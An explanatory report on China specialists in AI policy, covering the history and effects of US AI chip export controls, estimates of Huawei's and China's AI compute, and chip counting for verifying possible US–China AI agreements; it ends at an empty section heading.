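# China Expertise and AI Risk: Competitive and Cooperative Work

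## What China specialists do in AI policy

A China specialist in AI policy is someone whose work on artificial intelligence relies on knowledge of China's language, institutions, companies or politics. They translate Chinese policy documents, estimate what Chinese companies and chip factories can produce, brief officials, help draft rules, and bring Chinese and foreign experts together. Competitive work aims to keep the United States and its allies ahead of China in AI, or to slow China down. Cooperative work aims to reduce the risks that both countries face from AI, through analysis, dialogue or joint research. The most serious are catastrophic risks, which could cause very large and lasting harm: loss of human control over AI, misuse that kills huge numbers of people, or a war between great powers.

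American controls on selling advanced AI chips to China began in October 2022 and remain in force as of December 2026, and the Commerce Department tightened them in mid-November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two governments have also begun an official dialogue on AI risk, through which they will share testing methods and open a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

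### Chips, controls and AGI

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips that are very different from those in a phone or laptop. One H100, which the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022, costs about $40,000, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. An AI chip consists mainly of a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores data and feeds it to the logic die. A company's supply of compute depends on how many chips it makes and how well each one performs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures chips in "H100-equivalents" so that it can add weak chips to strong ones.

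Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods or require a licence for it. Here the goods are mainly advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Sellers need a licence for chips above a performance threshold. One measure used is total processing performance, roughly the arithmetic a chip can do per second, weighted by the precision of the numbers. Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and better memory, exceeds that threshold almost tenfold, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The Trump administration nevertheless decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales, and in November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence.

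Much of the concern about chips comes from expectations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for AGI. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, remarked in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that no memo will announce its arrival, and that one could argue a form of it already exists. Some planners still expect the first country to reach AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the belief that the winner "will usher in the hundred-year dynasty".

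A lead in AI can be measured in months, model quality or compute, and people who disagree about its size are often measuring different things. Edelman said the American lead was three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom you ask. The gap in compute is far wider (see Epoch AI's figures below).

### The daily work

Much of the job begins with documents that few people in Washington can read. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recently translated a draft Chinese policy on datasets for training industrial AI models and a government plan for using AI in education. Both appear in *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest from ETO, a CSET project that follows Chinese sources. The digest also includes a trade news item reporting that five Japanese chip equipment makers' sales in China had fallen by 12%, and that Chinese firms'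 share of that market had risen from 10% to 21% between 2021 and 2025. To learn how fast China is replacing foreign machines, an analyst will collect dozens of items like that.

Someone who reads enough of this material can form a view of what the Chinese government wants. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He says its leaders want AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and that AGI is mostly not their overriding goal. If Chan is right, much American talk about a race to AGI assumes a priority that China's leaders mostly don't share. This judgement could be wrong, because published plans show only what officials are willing to put in print, and Chan grants that some founders of Chinese AI companies do talk about AGI.

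China specialists also present their findings to officials. In April 2026, Chan submitted written testimony to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. Chan explained that Chinese labs work hard on efficiency partly because they have far less compute than their American competitors, and attributed the shortage to export controls, weaker domestic chips and scarcer capital. Other specialists help write the rules. An amendment that Representative Moylan (2026) submitted in the House in June would require a report on chip designers, including the number and types of chips each produced in the past year, a projection for the next year, and the factories they used. Drafting such a clause requires knowing which of those figures an outsider can obtain.

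Dialogue requires different skills. Unlike track-one talks, which are held officially between governments, track-two dialogues are unofficial talks in which experts from the two countries can float ideas without committing anybody. The National Committee on U.S.–China Relations (NCUSCR) runs track-two dialogues and programmes for policymakers. It also presents specialists to the public, as in *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), a conversation about the November summit with Chan as one of the guests. Small language choices can weaken a message in such settings. 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* gives the example of "existential risk", the usual English term for threats to humanity's survival. One possible Chinese translation is very close to the name of a computer game, so it lacks the gravity a speaker would want.

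### One estimate with two uses

Competitive and cooperative work overlap most clearly in estimates of how many AI chips China can make. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, shows how analysts produce these figures.

China specialists can start with the factories that make Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei depends increasingly on SMIC, China's main advanced chipmaker, to produce them. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. A wafer is a disc of silicon that a factory cuts into many chips, called dies. Making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 of those wafers. Factory capacity for logic chips is therefore probably not what limits Huawei's production, so the analyst has to look at memory.

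Epoch AI therefore counted memory, source by source, for 2026:

- 750,000 chips with a slower, more plentiful kind of memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT
- 430,000 with HBM left over from a stockpile of Samsung parts or smuggled in during 2025
- 240,000 with HBM from Chinese makers
- 80,000 with other smuggled HBM

Epoch AI's estimate comes to 1.5 million Huawei chips. It is pieced together from press reports about planned shipments, a teardown of an older chip, and a purported photograph of a new one, in which the memory seems to sit too far from the logic to be high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI calls the precise mix uncertain. The total is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. By that measure, Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of the estimate.

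IFP used an estimate of this kind for a competitive purpose. Just before the H200 decision, it expected Chinese output in 2026 to reach only 1–2% of American production. (Foreign memory probably explains much of the gap between this and Epoch AI's figure, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay around 1% of Nvidia with Chinese-made HBM alone.) IFP argued that because Chinese factories cannot meet Chinese demand, an H200 sold to China would seldom replace a Huawei chip and would instead add to China's total. It calculated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly produced AI compute as China in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The same reasoning applies to where to set an export threshold. A threshold below the H200 restricts China's supply because China can't make millions of equally good chips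 itself.

If the two governments agreed to limit how they train the most powerful models, each would want verification, meaning technical or legal ways to check that the other is complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one approach, which is to locate the chips at some starting point, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keep track of them. To check a declaration, inspectors need an independent count to compare it with. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's count, which covers 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, 1.12 million of them attributed to China. This count measures the existing stock, and production estimates cover the chips added each year.

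Suppose China declares that Huawei made 780,000 H100-equivalents in a year, and outside analysts estimate 880,000. Inspectors could then ask China to account for the other 100,000. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones, so the missing chips could be hidden in a dozen or so small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous models come to need less compute. That makes an accurate count of production more valuable, because chips that inspectors track from the factory never become hidden.

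Knowledge of smuggling can also serve both competitive and cooperative work. Officials who enforce export controls want to find smuggling routes and close them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would have national authorities infiltrate smuggling networks and pass what they learn to international inspectors.

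An estimate precise enough to justify an export control may be much too loose to verify a treaty. It hardly matters for the H200 decision whether Huawei makes 4% or 6% as much compute as Nvidia. But the difference matters to an inspector, because it is about half a million H100-equivalents, enough to fill fifty data centres of the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect.

### Who employs China specialists

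Competitive and cooperative work are best thought of as the ends of a range, and one institute can do both. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit in California, runs an initiative to close gaps in the enforcement of chip controls. As part of that initiative, Tang and Tran (2026) judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales help Chinese firms make up for their lack of compute in the short term. The institute also runs an initiative on reducing AI risk. In *Before the first AI crisis*, institute staff Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) examined the plan for an incident line between Washington and Beijing.

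One piece of work can also serve both competitive and cooperative aims. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports on former officials who favoured safety talks partly because such talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

Most employers still lean toward either competitive or cooperative work. Security think tanks mostly lean competitive. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, David Feith told Congress that America's advantage will last only if American and allied policy preserves it, and added, "That is what export controls are for." Foreign-policy institutes such as Brookings are nearer the middle and publish on both competition and preventing accidents.

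Government offices do both competitive and cooperative work. The House Select Committee on the CCP investigates how Chinese companies obtain chips, tools and models, including by renting restricted chips through the cloud. At Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the federal nuclear security agency, Camp and Bachman (2025) examined cooperation in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

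AI companies have a commercial interest in staying ahead of Chinese rivals, which pulls their China specialists toward competitive work. A chipmaker with Chinese customers has the opposite interest on export controls. Dialogue organisations such as NCUSCR focus on cooperative work, as do some research groups that study AI's long-term effects. AI Futures' *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check on each other using chip tracking and an international chip registry. A few specialists work in journalism. Yi-Ling Liu, who spoke at NCUSCR (2026) in June, was China editor at the news site Rest of World.

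People move between these places, and it is hard to tell from someone's job title where they will be in five years. Edelman went from graduate school to the State Department, became the Obama administration's chief cyber diplomat, worked on technology policy at the National Economic Council, and now holds posts at Brookings and MIT.

### Two disputes

Some China specialists are safety-motivated analysts, who entered AI policy mainly to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. Many of them came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, and that funded and recruited for AI safety work early on. By about 2018, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that helped start the movement, was encouraging readers to become China specialists. It wanted people who would try to help everyone equally, an attitude it found rare in foreign policy, where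 national interest often comes first.

Critics now say that the influence ran the other way, and that analysts who arrived with that outlook became hawkish, meaning that they came to favour pressure, restriction or superiority over accommodation in dealing with China. One dispute is whether this happened. The answer depends partly on what particular people wrote and when, and partly on why any of them changed position, which could be because of new evidence or a new employer.

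The other dispute is whether competitive work makes a catastrophe more or less likely. A larger American lead might allow more time for caution. It might also speed up the race or make Beijing less willing to agree to anything. In either of those cases, an analyst who works on export controls to prevent a catastrophe would be helping to make one more likely.

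## How specialist research fed into the chip export controls

The chip export controls of October 2022 are the clearest case of competitive work that went from research to law. Four of the officials behind them had worked at CSET, where three of the four had written about chips in 2020.

CSET opened in January 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a funder aligned with effective altruism that supports work on global health and the risks of advanced AI. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. CSET planned to spend its first two years on AI and advanced computing, and its researchers soon identified China's growing strength in AI as a security risk for the United States.

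The fullest accounts of what happened next are WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* (August 2025) and The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Both rely on interviews with former officials, many of them anonymous. Most of those named helped design the policy and still defend it, so they may misremember who thought what, and when, in their own favor. The 2020 papers are better evidence on that point because they were written before anyone knew how things would turn out.

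### The 2020 papers

*Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, February 2020) made ten proposals for working with allies on AI. Tarun Chhabra was one of its five authors. Most of the proposals concern matters such as shared datasets, privacy and common technical standards, and about two pages cover chips. China was importing more than $260 billion worth of chips a year, one and a half times what it spent on oil, and could not make leading-edge chips itself. Making such chips requires photolithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. The paper recommended that the United States coordinate export controls on these machines with the Netherlands and Japan, home to the main suppliers, and then agree with Taiwan and South Korea on the terms for selling AI chips to China. The aim was to keep China dependent on imported chips.

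Two months later, Khan and Flynn (2020) examined the economics of chipmaking in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. A leading chip factory cost more than $10 billion, so few companies could run one at a profit. Ninety-four chipmakers had or planned factories for 180-nanometre transistors, a size that dates from 1999, but only three had or planned factories for 5-nanometre ones. Machinery made up as much as 80% of a factory's cost. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan sold over 90% of that machinery, and Chinese companies sold about 2%. If the three governments blocked sales to Chinese factories, the factories would have nowhere else to buy the machinery, and the machines they already owned would gradually wear out.

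According to Khan and Flynn, China had 15.2% of the world's chip-factory capacity, but only 3% when they gave more weight to advanced production. They estimated that controls on tools would cut those shares to 10.6% and 0.2%.

They gave different advice on the chips themselves, recommending that the United States, Taiwan and South Korea keep selling them to China for peaceful commercial use and refuse only its military and surveillance apparatus. A Chinese company that can buy good chips abroad has little reason to buy worse ones at home, so continued sales would deprive China's chip industry of customers. The sellers would also keep some influence over how China used the chips.

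Ben Buchanan brought the subject to a wider audience in August with *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. Buchanan thought that policymakers worried about data and algorithms and neglected compute, even though the compute used in the top AI projects had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. He listed controls on chips as an option but preferred controls on chipmaking tools. Chip controls would remove Western competition, so China might build up its own chip industry, but it was less likely to succeed in building the tools. He wrote that the window for acting was "likely closing".

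Matheny served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. Its 2021 report similarly recommended that the United States and its allies coordinate export controls on advanced chipmaking tools. Chris McGuire, a State Department civil servant, led research for the commission.

The specialists' published proposals were mainly about chipmaking tools. The best-known part of the 2022 rule was a general ban on AI chip sales to China. Buchanan came closest to proposing such a ban, and Khan and Flynn had argued against one.

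### Into the White House

By 2021, Matheny, Chhabra, Khan, Buchanan and McGuire had joined the Biden administration and were working on the plan from the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Wire China reports that the team had instructions to start on tool controls during the presidential transition. But tool controls would leave Chinese developers free to buy the best American chips. Some officials decided that keeping China dependent was no longer enough, and the plan grew to cover the chips too.

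Buchanan attributes the team's confidence to the scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve when trained with more compute. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, he said that a 2020 paper on these laws and the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 that May had convinced the people heading into the administration. This can't fully explain the shift from controlling tools to controlling chips, because Buchanan already knew about GPT-3 when he wrote the August essay and still preferred to control tools.

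Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in a speech on 16 September 2022 that the United States would now seek "as large of a lead as possible" in the most advanced chips. Until then, he said, it had followed a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Kevin Wolf, a former export control official in the Obama administration, called the speech transformational in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra said the old standard, "n minus 2", became popular only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Western governments had never meant to guarantee the Soviets technology just two generations old, and Chhabra thought a China preparing for war with the United States should get no such guarantee either.

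The two aims diverge over time. Suppose chip performance doubles with each generation. Under a two-generation rule, the best chip China can buy always has a quarter of the performance of the best American one. Under a fixed ceiling, that share falls from a quarter to an eighth, and then to a sixteenth.

The White House team needed the Commerce Department, which runs export controls and also has the job of promoting economic growth. Alan Estevez took charge of export controls there in spring 2022, and Chhabra and Matheny told him over breakfast that they were planning something big. Estevez told WIRED that the White House wanted to restrict more items, while Commerce wanted a more tailored list. "Tarun and I argued all the time," he said, though they agreed on the direction. Biden told the team to "use a scalpel", and Sullivan spoke of a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict rules for a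 few technologies. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, sounded less convinced near the end of Biden's term, when she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" and described export controls as "speed bumps".

Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands were slow, and Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100. On 2 August, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. China sent almost two hundred planes into Taiwan's air defence zone within a week and fired missiles into the surrounding waters. A former official told The Wire China that this created an "enabling environment" for the controls. Later that month, officials told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell China the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. The full rule followed on 7 October, before any ally had agreed to join.

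### How the rule worked

Exporters needed a licence for a chip only if it met two conditions. Its total processing performance (trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bits per number) had to be at least 4,800, and its connections to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. Connections matter because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Commerce would deny licence applications for chips that met both conditions by default.

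Nvidia slowed the connections between its chips, kept most of their computing power, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, Commerce concluded that such chips were "nearly comparable" for training AI models. Sullivan later conceded in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that the connection-speed criterion "didn't make sense".

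The rule restricted the supply of tools to Chinese factories making advanced chips, which for logic chips meant 16 or 14 nanometres and below. Khan and Flynn had wanted a broader restriction on tools, one that denied China photolithography machines capable of 45 nanometres and below. The rule's restrictions on chips, however, were broader than those in the research.

Officials used the foreign direct product rule to stop sales by foreign companies. The rule lets the United States control goods made abroad with American technology. Nvidia's chips, for example, are made in Taiwan by TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, using American machines, so American law can cover them even if they never enter the United States. It can also cover advanced chips that no American company designed. McGuire explained the approach in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a 2026 podcast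 from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The Trump administration had used the rule in 2020 to stop Huawei from getting chips, and Biden's officials used it to stop all of China from getting certain kinds of chip.

They chose not to do the same with foreign tools. Sullivan wanted to negotiate with allies rather than coerce them, and in January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to impose their own controls, which were less restrictive than the American ones. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that China got more equipment as a result, and he was still unsure which approach would have been right. Buchanan would have preferred to do more, and sooner. The gap between the controls has lasted. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), the controls kept China from getting the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, but SMIC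 and other Chinese chipmakers are still acquiring and repurposing an older type.

Renting chips is another gap, because the controls cover their export but not their remote use. McGuire pointed out that a Chinese lab could lawfully train its next model entirely on an American company's cloud.

### What the officials were afraid of

The official reasons for the controls were China's military modernisation and its use of surveillance technology in human rights abuses. Former officials gave WIRED a wider range of reasons. Some had AGI explicitly in mind. Some feared that a powerful AI system would help its owner build even better ones, turning a small lead into an enormous one. Others worried about particular capabilities, such as propaganda, automated hacking and the design of biological weapons. Still others said their worries weren't directly about AI, and pointed to reporting that a Chinese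 company may have used American software to design chips for a supercomputer used in developing hypersonic missiles.

WIRED's list omits loss of human control over AI, the danger that many safety-motivated analysts care about most. CSET's own publications come somewhat closer to this concern. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* argues that if democracies control the production of advanced chips, they can ensure that technologies like AI "are developed and deployed safely and ethically".

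Chhabra told ChinaTalk that language models were a big focus in 2022, but when the team presented the policy, people found it easiest to understand that the same chips go into computers that model nuclear weapons. This was true, Chhabra added, but not at a scale that export controls would really affect. Buchanan insists that the public justification was "completely true" and that the controls were good policy even if AGI never arrives. These accounts are compatible, because an argument can be sound even if it isn't what motivated the people making it.

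The policy probably benefited from having so many justifications, since officials who disagreed about AI could still support the same rule. McGuire thought there was a strong possibility that the scaling laws would hold, but considered the controls worthwhile either way. Estevez, who had spent decades at the Pentagon, reasoned that military planners would prefer that China lag technologically, whether or not AI was about to take off.

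Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, doesn't believe the military explanation. He told The Wire China that the Chinese army will use AI whether or not China can buy a particular chip, and that the controls are really about economic competition. His explanation fits 2025, when Washington traded export controls for economic concessions, better than 2022, when officials knowingly cost American companies sales and got no trade deal in return.

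### Changes since 2022

- October 2023: Commerce replaced the connection-speed test with one for performance density, which is performance relative to the chip's size. This banned the A800 and H800. The rule also reached overseas facilities of companies with headquarters in China.
- December 2024: Commerce restricted high-bandwidth memory and extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chipmaking tools, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands.
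- January 2025: In its last days, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which regulated AI chip sales worldwide.
- April 2025: The Trump administration banned the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the earlier rules had left alone. It reversed itself in July, and in August Trump announced licences in exchange for 15% of the revenue.
- May 2025: Commerce announced that it had rescinded the diffusion rule. (McGuire said in 2026 that the rule was still technically on the books and that nobody was enforcing it.)
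- December 2025: Trump agreed to H200 sales.
- November 2026: AsiaOne reported that Commerce had tightened the controls in the middle of the month.

The 2023 revision reopened the argument over how broad the controls should be. Four former officials told The Wire China that the agencies debated the new threshold for months. One source said that Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and that the White House and the other three agencies refused.

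The diffusion rule was a response to fears that China was getting chips through third countries such as the United Arab Emirates. It limited plans for large computing clusters in a middle tier of countries and, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted, encouraged companies to build more data centres in the United States. Michael Horowitz, a defence official who worked on the rule, described an unavoidable trade-off. The more American chips there are around the world, the more will probably end up in China, but restricting them leaves markets that Chinese companies could fill.

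The H200 decision went against the aim Sullivan had announced in 2022, and a speaker in CFR's *Media Briefing* called the reversal very significant. McGuire said in 2026 that the administration had approved some sales, probably fewer than the companies wanted, and doubted that any chips had shipped yet. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes bills that members of Congress have proposed to close the remaining gaps, including the MATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act and the Chip Security Act.

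### How much the specialists caused

Gregory Allen of CSIS calls CSET and the AI commission the two most influential institutions outside government in shaping the controls. But the Trump administration had already restricted technology sales to China. In 2018 it persuaded the Netherlands to block the sale of a cutting-edge lithography machine to China. In 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, so that American companies needed a licence to supply it. This hurt Huawei much less than officials had promised, because companies argued that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. The administration responded in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, and also put SMIC on the Entity List. WIRED notes that military modernisation, human rights and unfair trade were reason enough for these measures, without any vision of advanced AI. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan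 on Keeping Ahead of China*, Sullivan says of the technology restrictions that Trump's officials "started them, and we really built it out into a full strategy".

The parts of the 2022 rule have different histories. Some tightening of controls on chipmaking tools was probably coming even without the specialists' research. The United States and its allies already controlled these tools. According to CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints*, the main weakness of those controls was that governments often granted licences for China. The specialists contributed little to the foreign direct product rule, because Trump's officials had used it against Huawei while CSET was still publishing its papers.

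The ban on AI chips is much harder to explain without the specialists. It surprised Nvidia and close observers. Doug O'Laughlin of SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that one of the biggest shocks was that American companies would not be selling China AI chips at all. On its own, the Commerce Department would likely have written a narrower rule, and the ban came out weeks before ChatGPT made AI a mainstream concern. Several former officials credit Chhabra's determination and bureaucratic skill in particular.

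Without this group, Washington might well have banned AI chip sales anyway, but later, perhaps in 2023 after ChatGPT had drawn wide attention. Chinese companies would have had those extra months to buy H100s. If that's right, the specialists' main effect was to bring the ban forward by about a year. They did this mostly through government jobs, since the ban went further than their papers had.

Congress played a smaller part in the original decision. It created the AI commission, and both parties welcomed the rule, but most of the pressure The Wire China describes came later. In 2023, for instance, Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused the export control bureau of too often putting commercial interests ahead of national security. The Taiwan crisis affected the timing by a few months at most, since Biden had approved the controls well before Pelosi's visit.

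Trump's second term is a rough test of what happens when the specialists leave. In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and the administration later closed the directorate that had designed the controls. The export control bureau lost at least 30% of its policy and licensing staff. "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists," one former official said. Chip policy then loosened, as you'd expect if the specialists had been keeping it strict. But Trump also wanted a trade deal, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was lobbying him directly. Either might have been enough to loosen the policy. Most of the Biden-era controls still survived, which suggests that by then they had support well beyond the people who designed them.

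### What knowledge of China contributed

Few of these officials were primarily China specialists. Buchanan had worked on cyber operations, McGuire on nuclear arms control, and Matheny on existential risk. Much of the expertise required for the rule also had nothing to do with China. Trade lawyers were needed to determine how far the foreign direct product rule could reach, and a former Commerce official recalled that Chhabra's team stretched the existing law "as far as it could go". Setting the thresholds required chip engineering, and the mistakes that officials now regret are mostly engineering ones. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have used performance density from the start and restricted high-bandwidth memory earlier.

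Knowledge of China helped identify where controls would hurt. Khan and Flynn found that by 2017, one of China's state chip funds had put 65% of its early spending into factories and only 8% into tools and materials. Those factories would still need foreign machines. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* also found serious weaknesses in Chinese toolmakers. Other CSET research supported the military argument for controls by finding that China's armed forces relied on American technology for their AI chips.

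The most important contribution was a judgement about Beijing's intentions, which engineers and lawyers could not settle. Khan and Flynn's case for continuing to sell chips depended on the idea that imports would weaken China's drive to make its own. Chhabra came to think that nothing would weaken it. In his 2025 account, the first Trump administration's actions against Huawei and another Chinese telecoms company, ZTE, had taught Beijing that relying on American technology was risky. China's usual approach was to "buy it until you can make it" and then push the foreign supplier out. If Beijing was going to replace American chips in any case, selling them would strengthen Chinese AI in the meantime without making China dependent on them for long. But if Khan and Flynn were right in 2020, the ban gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they had lacked.

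Beijing's reaction was harder to predict. Former White House officials told WIRED they had worked intensively on how China might retaliate but did not know whether it would target a company like Apple, cut off critical minerals or do something else. Sullivan says they kept the controls narrow partly to avoid a massive response, and that they knew the United States depended on China for rare earths but did too little about it. China later restricted a growing range of minerals. In July 2025, the Trump administration lifted its controls on chip-design software after Beijing agreed to resume some rare earth sales.

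## What the controls did to the gap between American and Chinese AI

The people who designed the chip controls wanted to widen the American lead in AI. The size of that lead now depends on whether it is measured by China's supply of new chips, the total compute its companies can use or the quality of its best models. In 2026 Huawei is making about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Chinese companies can use very roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute. Their best public models are about three to eight months behind the best American ones.

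### Chip production

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), Chris McGuire, who helped design the controls, argued that they are holding back Chinese chips. He compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published product plans, then multiplied each chip's performance by the number its maker was likely to produce.

The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the plans implied that the gap would grow to seventeen times by late 2027. Huawei planned for its 2026 chips to have less processing power than the Ascend 910C it was already selling. In June 2026, Feith told Congress that one of these new chips, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. McGuire thinks Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, is stuck at 7 nanometres because it can't buy the machines it needs for anything finer. Nvidia last used a 7-nanometre process for the A100,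 in 2020.

The number of chips is less certain. For 2025, the Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire assumed 400,000 for 2025 and a million for 2026, then repeated the calculation with both figures doubled. Even with the doubled figures, Huawei would have only 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026 falls between McGuire's two figures for that year. Some of Huawei's supply may also depend on old stock that it can't replace. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, and it is unclear how many recent chips use them.

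In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire calculated that Huawei would need about 200 million chips in 2027 to match Nvidia. Making them would take 11 million wafers a year if 30% of the dies work, 75% survive packaging and half of production goes to AI. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC's advanced factories can process about 720,000 wafers in 2026. McGuire simplified by assuming that both companies make only their best chips, but the shortfall is fifteenfold, so the calculation could be well off and Huawei would still fall short.

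Legal imports have done little to fill the gap recently. Until December 2025, the best Nvidia chip that China could buy was the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power, and Beijing blocked imports of it. McGuire thought the block was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. Brookings' *Ball game's over* instead treats American companies as having already lost China's AI chip market. The slow start of H200 sales doesn't show which view is right, because Washington probably approved fewer sales than the companies wanted.

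### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Some of it may have come through Malaysia, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $40,000 each, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 80,000 H100s. So if the median is right, most smuggled compute probably took other routes.

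On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He told the Senate Banking Committee that computers were "being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing chips on to China. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was doing so and that no company can stop smuggling on its own. The admission matters politically because Nvidia has lobbied against the controls, but it does little to narrow Epoch AI's range.

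The controls also allow Chinese companies to rent chips in foreign data centres. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts American cloud companies' holdings at about 16 million H100-equivalents and, after allowing for what American labs rent, concludes that Chinese companies could be using anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million, a range so wide that the true figure is effectively unknown. Even the lower bound is about as large as the median estimate for smuggling.

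### Total compute

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That was less than any of the top American cloud companies owned, and the share had fallen over time. The figure seems to leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million H100-equivalents to China, and adding the median smuggling estimate brings the total to about 1.8 million.

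Estimates that include rented chips are higher. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and estimated access to Western clouds, and got 2.7 million. In a companion piece, a colleague estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need and got 2.8 million. The two didn't compare numbers until both had finished. The colleague called the second estimate less precise and acknowledged that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Still, the agreement between the estimates is some evidence against the top of the range for rented compute, which would make China's total several times larger.

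H100-equivalents also overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI calculate them from a chip's peak operations per second, and by that measure Huawei's Ascend 910C is only a little worse than an H100. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI labs, found that it performs only 60% as well in practice. A Chinese lab with a million H100-equivalents of Huawei chips therefore has less usable compute than an American lab with a million H100s.

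### The best models

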